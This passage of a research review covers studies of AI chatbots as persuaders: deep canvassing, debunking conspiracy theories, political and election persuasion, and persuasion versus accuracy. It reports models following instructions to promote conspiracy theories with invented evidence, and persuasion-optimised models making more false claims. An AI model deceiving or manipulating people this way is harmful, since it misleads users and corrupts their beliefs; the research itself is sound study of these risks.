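Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't solve this problem. Someone who knows the chatbot is a machine may still believe the mother is real, just as a reader of an online encyclopaedia assumes the people in it existed. Novels also change minds with invented people, but their readers know they are reading fiction. In a canvassing conversation, a story is evidence of how a policy or prejudice affects people, so an invented story is false evidence.

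An invented character may also be a stereotype. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* raises this concern about chatbots that play a political opponent, since LLMs may caricature the group they are supposed to represent. A model that invents an immigrant to suit each listener could repeat such a caricature in many conversations, with no real immigrant present to object to it.

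But an AI canvasser doesn't need to invent stories. The video experiment suggests that a true story about a stranger can work as well as a personal one, and Offer-Westort's agent used third-person stories that people had written beforehand. Campaigners could give a chatbot real accounts, used with permission, and have it state the source of each. *GroupEnvoy* (2026) describes a related chatbot that openly conveys another group's perspectives instead of posing as a member. Nobody has yet compared true and invented stories in an AI conversation, so it is unknown whether honesty would make the method less persuasive.

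A smaller problem is that a canvasser who says "I'm curious what you think" usually means it, while a chatbot says it because its instructions call for warmth. But people may find it easier to admit a prejudice to software than to a canvasser whose opinion of them matters, and this advantage doesn't depend on deceiving them.

### Deliberation or persuasion?

Deep canvassing is persuasion in the sense used here, because the organisers choose the conclusion before the conversations begin. Canvassers listen to voters but don't expect to change their own views on immigration. Fishkin defines deliberation as requiring participants to stay open to changing their minds, but deep canvassing requires this only of the voter.

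Deep canvassing is an unusually respectful kind of persuasion, though. Canvassers are open about their position, ask about both sides of the issue and let voters draw their own conclusions. In Miami they showed voters a video with arguments for and against the law. Galley, in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that offering people reasons to change their minds on a moral question is an essential way of recognising them as rational. On this view, giving up on prejudiced voters would be more insulting than trying to persuade them.

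Whether this defence covers deep canvassing depends on whether a story counts as a reason. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, asks when a persuasive strategy produces a rational change of attitude. For deep canvassing, the evidence is mixed. Luis's story gives Walt relevant information about what a policy does to someone he had not considered. But Kalla and Broockman think stories work partly by putting people in "a less critical state of mind", which is worrying by the test of freedom from manipulation. One sympathetic case is also weak evidence of what is typical, and an opponent of immigration could answer with a true story about a crime.

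In principle, the method would serve that opponent too. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda and Dovidio, 2026), 658 White Americans talked with GPT-4o about either Latin American immigrants or, in the control group, an unrelated topic. For the conversations about immigrants, the researchers told the model to stress the American identity that both groups share, a dual identity, or the cultural boundaries between them. Participants whose language moved closer to the theme of separateness were less willing to act on immigrants' behalf. This is only a correlation, but changing the model's instructions was enough to turn the conversation toward separateness.

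Crabtree and colleagues reply that many scholars consider persuasion legitimate, and even necessary, when it promotes inclusion and tolerance. This argument is more convincing for reducing prejudice than for changing views on policy. People can't deliberate as moral equals if some despise the others, so reducing contempt for a group may help later deliberation, whatever policy results. But whether to give unauthorised immigrants legal status is one of the questions deliberation is supposed to settle. The experiments pursued both aims in the same conversation, and some of their questions don't clearly separate the two, such as whether people would mind living in an area with undocumented immigrants.

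The difference matters more when an AI holds the conversation. To use human canvassers, a campaign has to find hundreds of people who believe in its cause and are willing to talk about their own lives, which limits what it can promote this way, whereas a chatbot only needs written instructions. Kalla and Broockman expect that if both sides of an issue used deep canvassing, the effects on policy views might cancel out, but voters might still become more tolerant of people who disagree with them. No experiment has tested this with human canvassers or with AI.

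## AI conversations about conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as a secret plot by powerful people. Some plots are real, but many popular theories contradict good evidence. Psychologists have often assumed that arguing with believers is useless. One common explanation is that a theory gives people a sense of control or belonging, so they have a motive to ignore evidence against it. Earlier attempts to change these beliefs had little success. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that about half of the attempts were priming exercises, such as prompting people to think analytically, and that these mostly had small effects. Conversations with AI have had much larger effects, and the first study of these conversations made the strongest early claim that a chatbot can change people's minds for months.

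### The 2024 experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and participants rated that statement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above.

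These believers then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model over about eight minutes. In the treatment group, the model received each participant's reasons for believing the theory and tried to persuade them that it was wrong. The control group discussed a neutral topic with the model. The researchers told all participants that they were talking to an AI.

The model could address the specific evidence a person relied on. Suppose someone thinks the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave. A general leaflet on the Apollo programme may never mention the flag, but the model can explain that a horizontal rod along the top edge held the flag out.

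Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Treated participants' belief fell by about 20% from its initial level. In the first experiment, 27.4% of them finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Those below the midpoint had come to think the theory was more likely false than true, though not all of them rejected it outright. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who considered the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

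The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Belief had not changed significantly since the end of the conversation. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories, which the model had not discussed, also fell by about 3 points immediately after the conversation.

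*Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. Their corrected archive of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, includes 2,044 believers in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the original paper, and still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, and the researchers say the corrected ones are similar in size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy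 theories*).

### Facts, stories and the messenger

The conversations could have worked because of the facts, the model's friendly manner, the length of its answers or people's trust in a machine they saw as neutral. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by changing one feature at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
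|---|---|
| Original design | 10.9 |
| Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| Answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Model persuades without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence differed reliably from the original. In that version, the model instead used analogies, stories and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims and first responders of 9/11. In doorstep canvassing on immigration, by contrast, exchanging stories mattered and arguments alone achieved almost nothing. This may be because canvassers were trying to change how voters felt about a group of people, while the chatbot was disputing an account of events. But no experiment has compared facts and stories on both kinds of subject.

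Telling people the AI's purpose reduced its effect little, if at all, which is encouraging for freedom from manipulation. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points, so it may have missed moderate effects of disclosure, warmth or length. The version without evidence also lacked sources, precise claims and logical argument, so the experiment doesn't show which of these mattered most.

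A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested whether the conversation was necessary. The full conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic. A single message that answered the participant's own reasons reduced it by 10.3 points, or about 79% as much. Most of the effect seems to come from that one tailored reply, though the back-and-forth may add something.

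A general list of facts appears to do much less. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories about these events by 7.0 and 7.5 points more than unrelated chats did, and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a fixed list of the known facts did. This implies that the list reduced belief by only about 1 point. The list was neither personal nor interactive, so these experiments can't show whether personalization or interaction matters more, but the single-message result suggests that personalization does.

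The effects were also smaller than those for older theories, perhaps because so little was known in the first few days. After the assassination attempt on Trump, the model did less rebutting and more often pointed out how much was still unknown. Evidence that these conversations protect people against later theories is mixed. Two months afterwards, participants who had discussed the first attempt on Trump with the model were less likely to think that the truth about a second incident would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on theories about an attack on a Michigan church a few weeks later.

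Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether chatbots reduce these beliefs simply because people defer to a machine. Among the 955 participants reported in the preprint, those who thought they were talking to a human expert reduced their belief about as much as those who knew they were talking to an AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed on health theories despite being recognised as AI.

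When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, people with more trust in AI changed their minds more, but belief in conspiracy theories still fell by nearly 11 points among those with fairly low trust. A human with the same facts might therefore be as persuasive, but no human has a ready answer to every piece of evidence for every theory.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories

Antisemitic theories are a harder test because they are centuries old and bound up with prejudice. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues published by the Anti-Defamation League, studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six such theories, such as that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants discussed their belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a control group talked with it about working from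 home. A third group only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more among participants who had the conversation than in the control group, about the same difference as in the 2024 experiments. It also fell by 9.3 points more than in the group that saw only the warning. If participants had only been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, the warning should have worked nearly as well as the conversation.

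The participants' reasons also varied too much for a standard leaflet to address them well. Of the claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement", a theory about the demographic replacement of white Christians, 60% were each made by only one person.

About five weeks later, 896 participants answered again. Average belief in the treatment group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, and was now 70.3, so 80% of the fall remained. But belief in the control group had also fallen somewhat, without any rebuttal. The researchers therefore used a regression to estimate how much of each person's immediate change remained at the follow-up. The estimate was 0.49, or about half, on a scale where 1 would mean all of it and 0 none.

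This is a weaker result than the 2024 finding of no decay, though part of the difference may come from the method. The 2024 study looked for a change in belief between surveys, which is closer to the calculation that gives 80% here. Either way, a substantial part of the effect lasted more than a month.

The conversations had less effect on attitudes towards Jews, and average favourability didn't change. It rose by 7.3 points among the 266 people who had started with an unfavourable view, but the groups no longer differed significantly when compared directly at the follow-up. The conversations also reduced belief less among the most antisemitic participants. Everyone in the study had agreed to take a survey, but a public chatbot can only help people who are willing to talk to it, as Rabb and colleagues point out. Some might see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy.

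### Models that argue for conspiracy theories

If a chatbot can use facts to talk people out of a false belief, it might also be able to talk them into one by inventing evidence. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. In all but one experiment, they allowed the model to invent evidence.

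| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two experiments, the models were about as good at promoting theories as at debunking them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, since it followed the instruction to promote a theory in 97% of conversations. Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

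Instructing the model to use only accurate claims cut the promotional effect by about two-thirds. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. When it did, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Fact-checkers would have trouble catching this, because each claim may be true even when the overall argument is false.

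These results qualify the finding that facts persuade conspiracy believers. People respond to claims that look like evidence, and they can't check most of those claims during a conversation, so whether they end up better informed depends largely on whether the system's claims are true.

Even a truthful system shouldn't argue against every theory its users bring. The researchers' automated fact-check classified 91% of participants' theories as false and 2% as true. But the topics included the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory, which is still disputed, so a fall in belief in that theory is not clearly an improvement.

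Debunking did have two advantages. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, compared with 7% for promotion. It also had more influence on what people said they would post. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote imaginary social media posts before and after the conversation. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of their theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion, it rose by no more than 9 points with any model, and the increase was not statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though the researchers didn't observe any real posts.

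Correction after the promotional conversations worked well. The researchers told participants that the AI might have lied, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the promotional conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction.

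The conditions for a correction were unusually good. It came immediately, from a chatbot that had read the whole conversation, after participants were told that the first chatbot might have deceived them. Someone who meets a dishonest chatbot in ordinary life may never be corrected, or only after repeating the claim to friends. Because the researchers corrected everyone for ethical reasons, the experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted otherwise.

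### Why the change may last

The effect of debunking seems to last longer than many effects on political attitudes. In the chatbot experiment on political attitudes that Vargiu and Nai discuss, for example, only a third of the shift remained after a month. Debunking may last longer because conspiracy theories rest on factual claims and the model's rebuttals are specific. Once a person learns that a rod held out the flag on the moon, the waving flag is no longer a reason to believe the landing was a hoax, unless they forget the explanation or come to doubt it.

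A view on how many immigrants to admit also depends on values and priorities, which no single fact can settle. Viewers in Kalla and Broockman's television experiment, for instance, learned a relevant fact without changing their attitudes. And parties keep giving their supporters new reasons to return to their old position.

This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies gave people equally specific answers on a factual belief and a policy view and then tracked whether both changes lasted. Some evidence also counts against a simple division between factual beliefs and policy views. Nearly three-quarters of deep canvassing's effect on immigration policy views lasted for months, while researchers estimated that only about half of the change in antisemitic beliefs remained after five weeks.

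The way researchers measure belief may also contribute. In the antisemitism study, the follow-up showed participants the same summary of their theory that they had rated before, which may have reminded them of the conversation or their previous answer. A follow-up that asked about the theory in different words and seemed unrelated to the first study would better test whether people had really stopped believing it.

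## AI conversations compared with written messages and campaign advertisements

Researchers have tested whether conversations change political opinions more than messages that people only read or watch, and whether more of that change lasts. Three recent studies compared AI conversations with one-way messages, and two found that the conversations changed opinions more. Only one study followed up with participants after both kinds of persuasion, and it found that the conversations' advantage had almost disappeared a month later.

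### Conversation against a 200-word message

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports 76,977 responses collected between December 2024 and May 2025 from 42,357 British adults, some of whom took part more than once. Nineteen AI models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing any pay, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

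Some participants instead read a 200-word message that a model had written for the same purpose. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.6 points more. The researchers report that conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5. The 52% matches their point estimates, but the 41% does not, because 2.9 points on top of 6.1 is a 48% increase. Conversation was therefore about 50% more persuasive with both models.

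The researchers asked participants in the GPT-4o experiment for their opinions again a month later. The published article reports how much of the conversations' effect remained, and its supplement also reports this for the message. All of these figures cover only people who answered both surveys.

| GPT-4o | Immediate effect (points) | Effect after a month (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
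| 200-word message | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Conversation on the same ten issues | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Conversation on a wider set of issues | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |

In a direct comparison, the AI conversation initially moved people 2.94 points further than the written message, but a month later this lead had shrunk by 2.84 points, leaving their effects almost the same. The size of the decline is uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.5 to 5.2 points, so a small lasting advantage for the conversation is still possible.

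The message's effect after a month could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points, or about 25% to 74% of its initial effect, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the effects of written messages last better. But these figures don't suggest that a larger share of the change lasts when people talk to a chatbot. Either forgetting or a wish to please could explain why the extra movement faded.

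### Does effortful thinking make change last?

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo set out in the 1980s, gave good reason to expect the opposite result. According to the model, people can be persuaded by thinking hard about an argument and looking for objections, or by relying on a cue such as the speaker's apparent expertise. The first way takes more mental effort, or "elaboration," and the model predicts that more elaboration leads to larger and longer-lasting changes of opinion.

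Suppose a city wants to replace a traffic lane with a bus lane. Someone who skims a leaflet may agree because a transport engineer signed it, while someone who asks a chatbot what will happen to deliveries and then thinks of a further problem has thought more about the plan. If the conversation convinces that person, the new opinion should, according to the theory, be harder to change.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested whether conversation and tailoring make GPT-4 more persuasive. They ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting opinion in one of four ways:

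- a single general message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 made arguments;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help participants persuade themselves and introduced no new arguments.

The persuasive treatments generally moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, compared with control groups that read or talked about board games. Neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly better than the single general message. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest and had no significant effect on views about immigration.

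These results count against the theory's prediction of a larger change, and the British follow-up does not support its prediction of a more lasting one. But neither study measured how hard people were thinking. Everyone in the British experiments also had to explain their opinion in writing before the persuasion began, which may have led those who read the short message to think about it more than they otherwise would have. Thinking harder can also make people less persuaded, because they may notice flaws in the argument.

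Argyle and colleagues also asked whether participants saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. On immigration, participants moved towards their opponents' position without thinking better of them. Respect increased only after the two kinds of conversation about teachers, perhaps because GPT-4 often appealed to tolerance of different views in those chats. So persuasion that brings opinions closer together may do little to reduce hostility.

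### Why the two studies disagree

The findings on conversation conflict less than they appear to. If a written message moves people by 3 points and a conversation is 50% more persuasive, the conversation adds only 1.5 points. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. With just over 300 people in each condition of each experiment, they could easily have missed an advantage as large, in relative terms, as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found in much larger samples.

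Several differences could explain why all the effects were smaller in the American experiments. GPT-4 is an older model than GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and its messages may have been less convincing. The topics may matter more, because Americans have heard the main arguments about immigration many times, whereas the British study covered hundreds of issues, including many that people probably knew less about. The two studies also used different questions to measure opinion, so a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other.

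The conversations in the two studies also differed in length and content. In the American study, the treatments lasted a few minutes at most, and summaries of GPT-4's main argument were much the same whether it wrote one message or held a conversation. In the British study, a nine-minute conversation allowed many more claims than a 200-word message. Conversation may therefore persuade mainly by delivering more information, and less through the back-and-forth. *Just the Facts* also supports this explanation, since a single tailored reply had most of the effect of a full conversation. A fair test on political issues would compare a conversation with a written text containing as many claims.

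### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues varied the size of the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were modest. The researchers measured size by the amount of computation used to train a model and found this relationship:

extra persuasive effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(how many times more computation)

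Ten times as much computation adds about 1.6 points of opinion change, and a hundred times as much adds about 3.2. The pattern was clear among open models that the researchers had all trained for conversation in the same way, but not among commercial models, which each company trains differently. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be much larger.

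The newer version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points. The two are thought to be the same size, so the difference probably comes from post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. The gain was larger than the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computation.

The researchers also tried post-training models specifically for persuasion. One method trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but it made no significant difference. The other used a reward model, a second AI system trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

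Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, which had averaged 7.3. For Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, the effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A persuader with little money can therefore use an open model to persuade almost as well as a large company's model, and may also avoid its safeguards.

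### Facts, and the poor result for deep canvassing

The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, and others described particular strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. The next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.4 points.

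Instructions to use deep canvassing or appeal to moral values did significantly worse than simply telling the model to persuade. The deep canvassing result seems to contradict the doorstep experiments, but the instruction left out much of the method. It told the model to draw out the participant's views before making arguments, while storytelling, which seemed essential in the doorstep experiments, was a separate instruction.

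The studies also had different aims: the doorstep studies looked for lasting effects and lower prejudice, whereas the British experiments compared the eight instructions by their immediate effect on policy opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that people may find empathy less convincing from an AI. Their result is a good reason to doubt this particular instruction, but it provides little evidence about human canvassers or an AI that tells true stories.

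The factual instruction may have worked partly because it increased claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Under that instruction, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion. When the researchers varied the models and instructions, differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the resulting variation in persuasive effect.

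This is strong evidence that information matters, but the researchers randomly assigned the models' instructions, not the number of claims the models made. An instruction to use facts may also make a model sound more confident or stay closer to the subject. People may also be impressed by the number of claims without weighing each one, which would be much less reassuring than if they were learning from the evidence.

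### Personalisation

In the British experiments, chatbots were slightly more persuasive when they used personal data to tailor their arguments to each participant, a use of AI that many people fear. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and in later experiments added details such as age, gender and party. They also trained models and a reward model on this information. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from tailoring a single message to the reader's background and views.

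These experiments test whether having information about a person in advance makes a chatbot more persuasive. Even without that information, the model can tailor each reply to what the person has just said. Restricting the use of personal data could be worthwhile for privacy, but this evidence suggests it would leave most of a chatbot's persuasive power intact.

A gain of 0.4 points could still interest a campaign that talks to millions of people, since adding data to a chatbot's instructions costs little. But adding data would matter much less than the choice of model or the instruction to use facts.

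### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than inaccurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
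|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |

With the factual instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of accurate ones.

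The researchers also looked at the conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training, instruction and personalisation. These moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate, while a typical conversation contained 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. This works out to nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in a typical conversation.

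The inaccurate claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Conversations with more claims were more persuasive, but for a given number of claims, a larger share of inaccurate ones didn't increase persuasion. The researchers also told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test of whether lying persuades, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

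In the experiments on conspiracy theories, by contrast, models were much less effective at promoting a theory when they had to stick to accurate claims. This may be because a persuader can usually support either side of a policy question without making things up, but has far less true material to support a false theory.

A more persuasive model doesn't have to be less accurate, either. Among the open models that the researchers trained in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. A developer could also choose replies for both accuracy and predicted persuasiveness, though the study didn't test this.

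The chatbots in these experiments were assigned to argue one side, so even a perfectly accurate one would have left out the other. Participants said they learned more from conversations with more claims, but the researchers didn't test what they knew afterwards. A person can feel well informed after hearing 25 claims for one side even if several of them are wrong.

### Elections in the United States, Canada and Poland

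People's opinions about well-known politicians should be harder to change than their opinions on unfamiliar policies. Before three national elections, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to Nature Asia's press release about the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

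The researchers asked people to rate their preference between the candidates on a scale from 0 to 100, then compared those who had talked to one chatbot with those who had talked to the opposing one. In Canada and Poland, they also told some chatbots not to use facts and evidence.

| Election | Participants | Gap between the two groups (points) | Gap without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024: Harris or Trump | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
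| Canada, 2025: Carney or Poilievre | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025: Trzaskowski or Nawrocki | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

These gaps are not comparable with the effects in the British study, which measured a chatbot's effect against having no persuasive conversation. If the two American chatbots were equally effective, each moved the average participant by only about 1.4 points. On the same assumption, each chatbot in Canada and Poland moved people by about 5 points.

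The chatbots moved opposing voters most. Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. Science in Poland described these effects as about four times those of traditional advertising in 2016 and 2020. That comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, because Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's average of about 1.2 points per advertisement covers all viewers. Across all participants, the effect per chatbot was similar, at 1.4 points. Even this comparison is rough, because the questions differed between the two studies. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect".

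The conversations also changed how people said they would vote, though the study didn't observe actual votes. In the United States, support for Harris was 3.1 percentage points higher among people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot than among those who talked to the pro-Trump one. The equivalent difference was 8.4 points for Carney in Canada and 9.5 points for Trzaskowski in Poland.

The study's clearest evidence about how the chatbots persuaded people comes from the conversations in which the chatbots could not use facts, because the researchers assigned that restriction at random. The restriction reduced the persuasive effect by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland. Removing personalisation in Poland made no significant difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to show that personalisation had no effect.

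The researchers also ran an experiment with about 500 people in Massachusetts on a ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Among those without an extreme opinion, people who talked to the chatbot for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who talked to the one against it. Strong opponents ended up 14.8 points more favourable than a control group, while strong supporters became 5.6 points less favourable. Most people had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Donald Trump, so these results fit the idea that AI conversations have more influence where people know less. That idea would also help to explain the small effects that Argyle and colleagues found on immigration.

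The one-third retention that Vargiu and Nai report comes from the American presidential experiment. It is close to the 36% to 42% retained after conversations in the British study, but the initial shift was small, so very little remained. The American experiment had no written message for comparison, so it can't show whether conversation made the change last longer.

In the peer-review file, published as Rand (2025), *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one of the journal's referees also cautions that people who choose to talk to a chatbot for several minutes may be unusually open to persuasion. Another points out that moving from 100 to 98 on the scale may mean little if the person still strongly prefers the same candidate. The changes in voting intention partly address the second objection, but not the first.

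Most of the claims were accurate, but chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, even though the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the cause is an imbalance in what models "know". Voters on both sides have reason to worry, because a right-leaning campaign would get a less reliable advocate from the same model, and the people it talked to would hear more false claims.

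### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Comparing chatbots in one study with advertisements in another is risky because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, avoided this problem for one issue by testing chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment. Their two experiments tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, with 19,145 Americans.

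In the first experiment, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Others talked to one of four chatbots that argued for the same policy. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

These figures can't be compared directly with the other studies' scale points. Someone who moves from "neither agree nor disagree" to "somewhat agree" counts as a new supporter, although their opinion may have changed only slightly. Many small moves like this can produce a large increase in support.

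The researchers planned the same test for a video that opposed raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead. They then estimated the video's effect from an earlier study, adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The estimate was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The immigration result is better evidence because the adjustment can correct only for differences the researchers measured.

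All four chatbots outperformed the immigration video. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive, raising support by 22.4 points, and Grok 4 was the least, at 18.8. As in the British study, people who had a conversation received far more argument than those in the comparison group, because the video was much shorter. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation, while a speaker says perhaps 75 to 150 words in 30 to 60 seconds. A campaign might still reasonably compare a conversation with an advertisement, since those are its options, but it would need to consider how many people would choose to have the conversation and the cost of reaching them.

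The first experiment also tested the British study's exact instruction to use facts, which made no overall difference. It seemed to help three of the models slightly, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. Across both experiments, Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps Claude and Grok and substantially weakens GPT models. Perhaps newer models already use plenty of evidence when simply asked to persuade, though that wouldn't explain why GPT-4.1 got worse. Facts may still be important to persuasion, but telling a model to supply more of them doesn't reliably make it more persuasive.

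The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models, which argued against whichever position the participant held, but it included no advertisement. Both experiments measured opinions only immediately after the persuasion, so they can't show whether the chatbots' advantage over the video would have lasted. The longer tuition video that Chen, Kalla and colleagues tested earlier kept a larger share of its effect than the British study's AI conversations, but the comparison is uncertain because the studies used different follow-up periods and samples.

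## AI against expert human persuaders, and what remained months later

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against increasingly skilled human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. AI beat every group of humans in the short term. The paper's November 2026 version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, adds a follow-up survey, which found that most of the AI's effect and nearly all of the humans' effect had disappeared five to ten months later.

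### The contest

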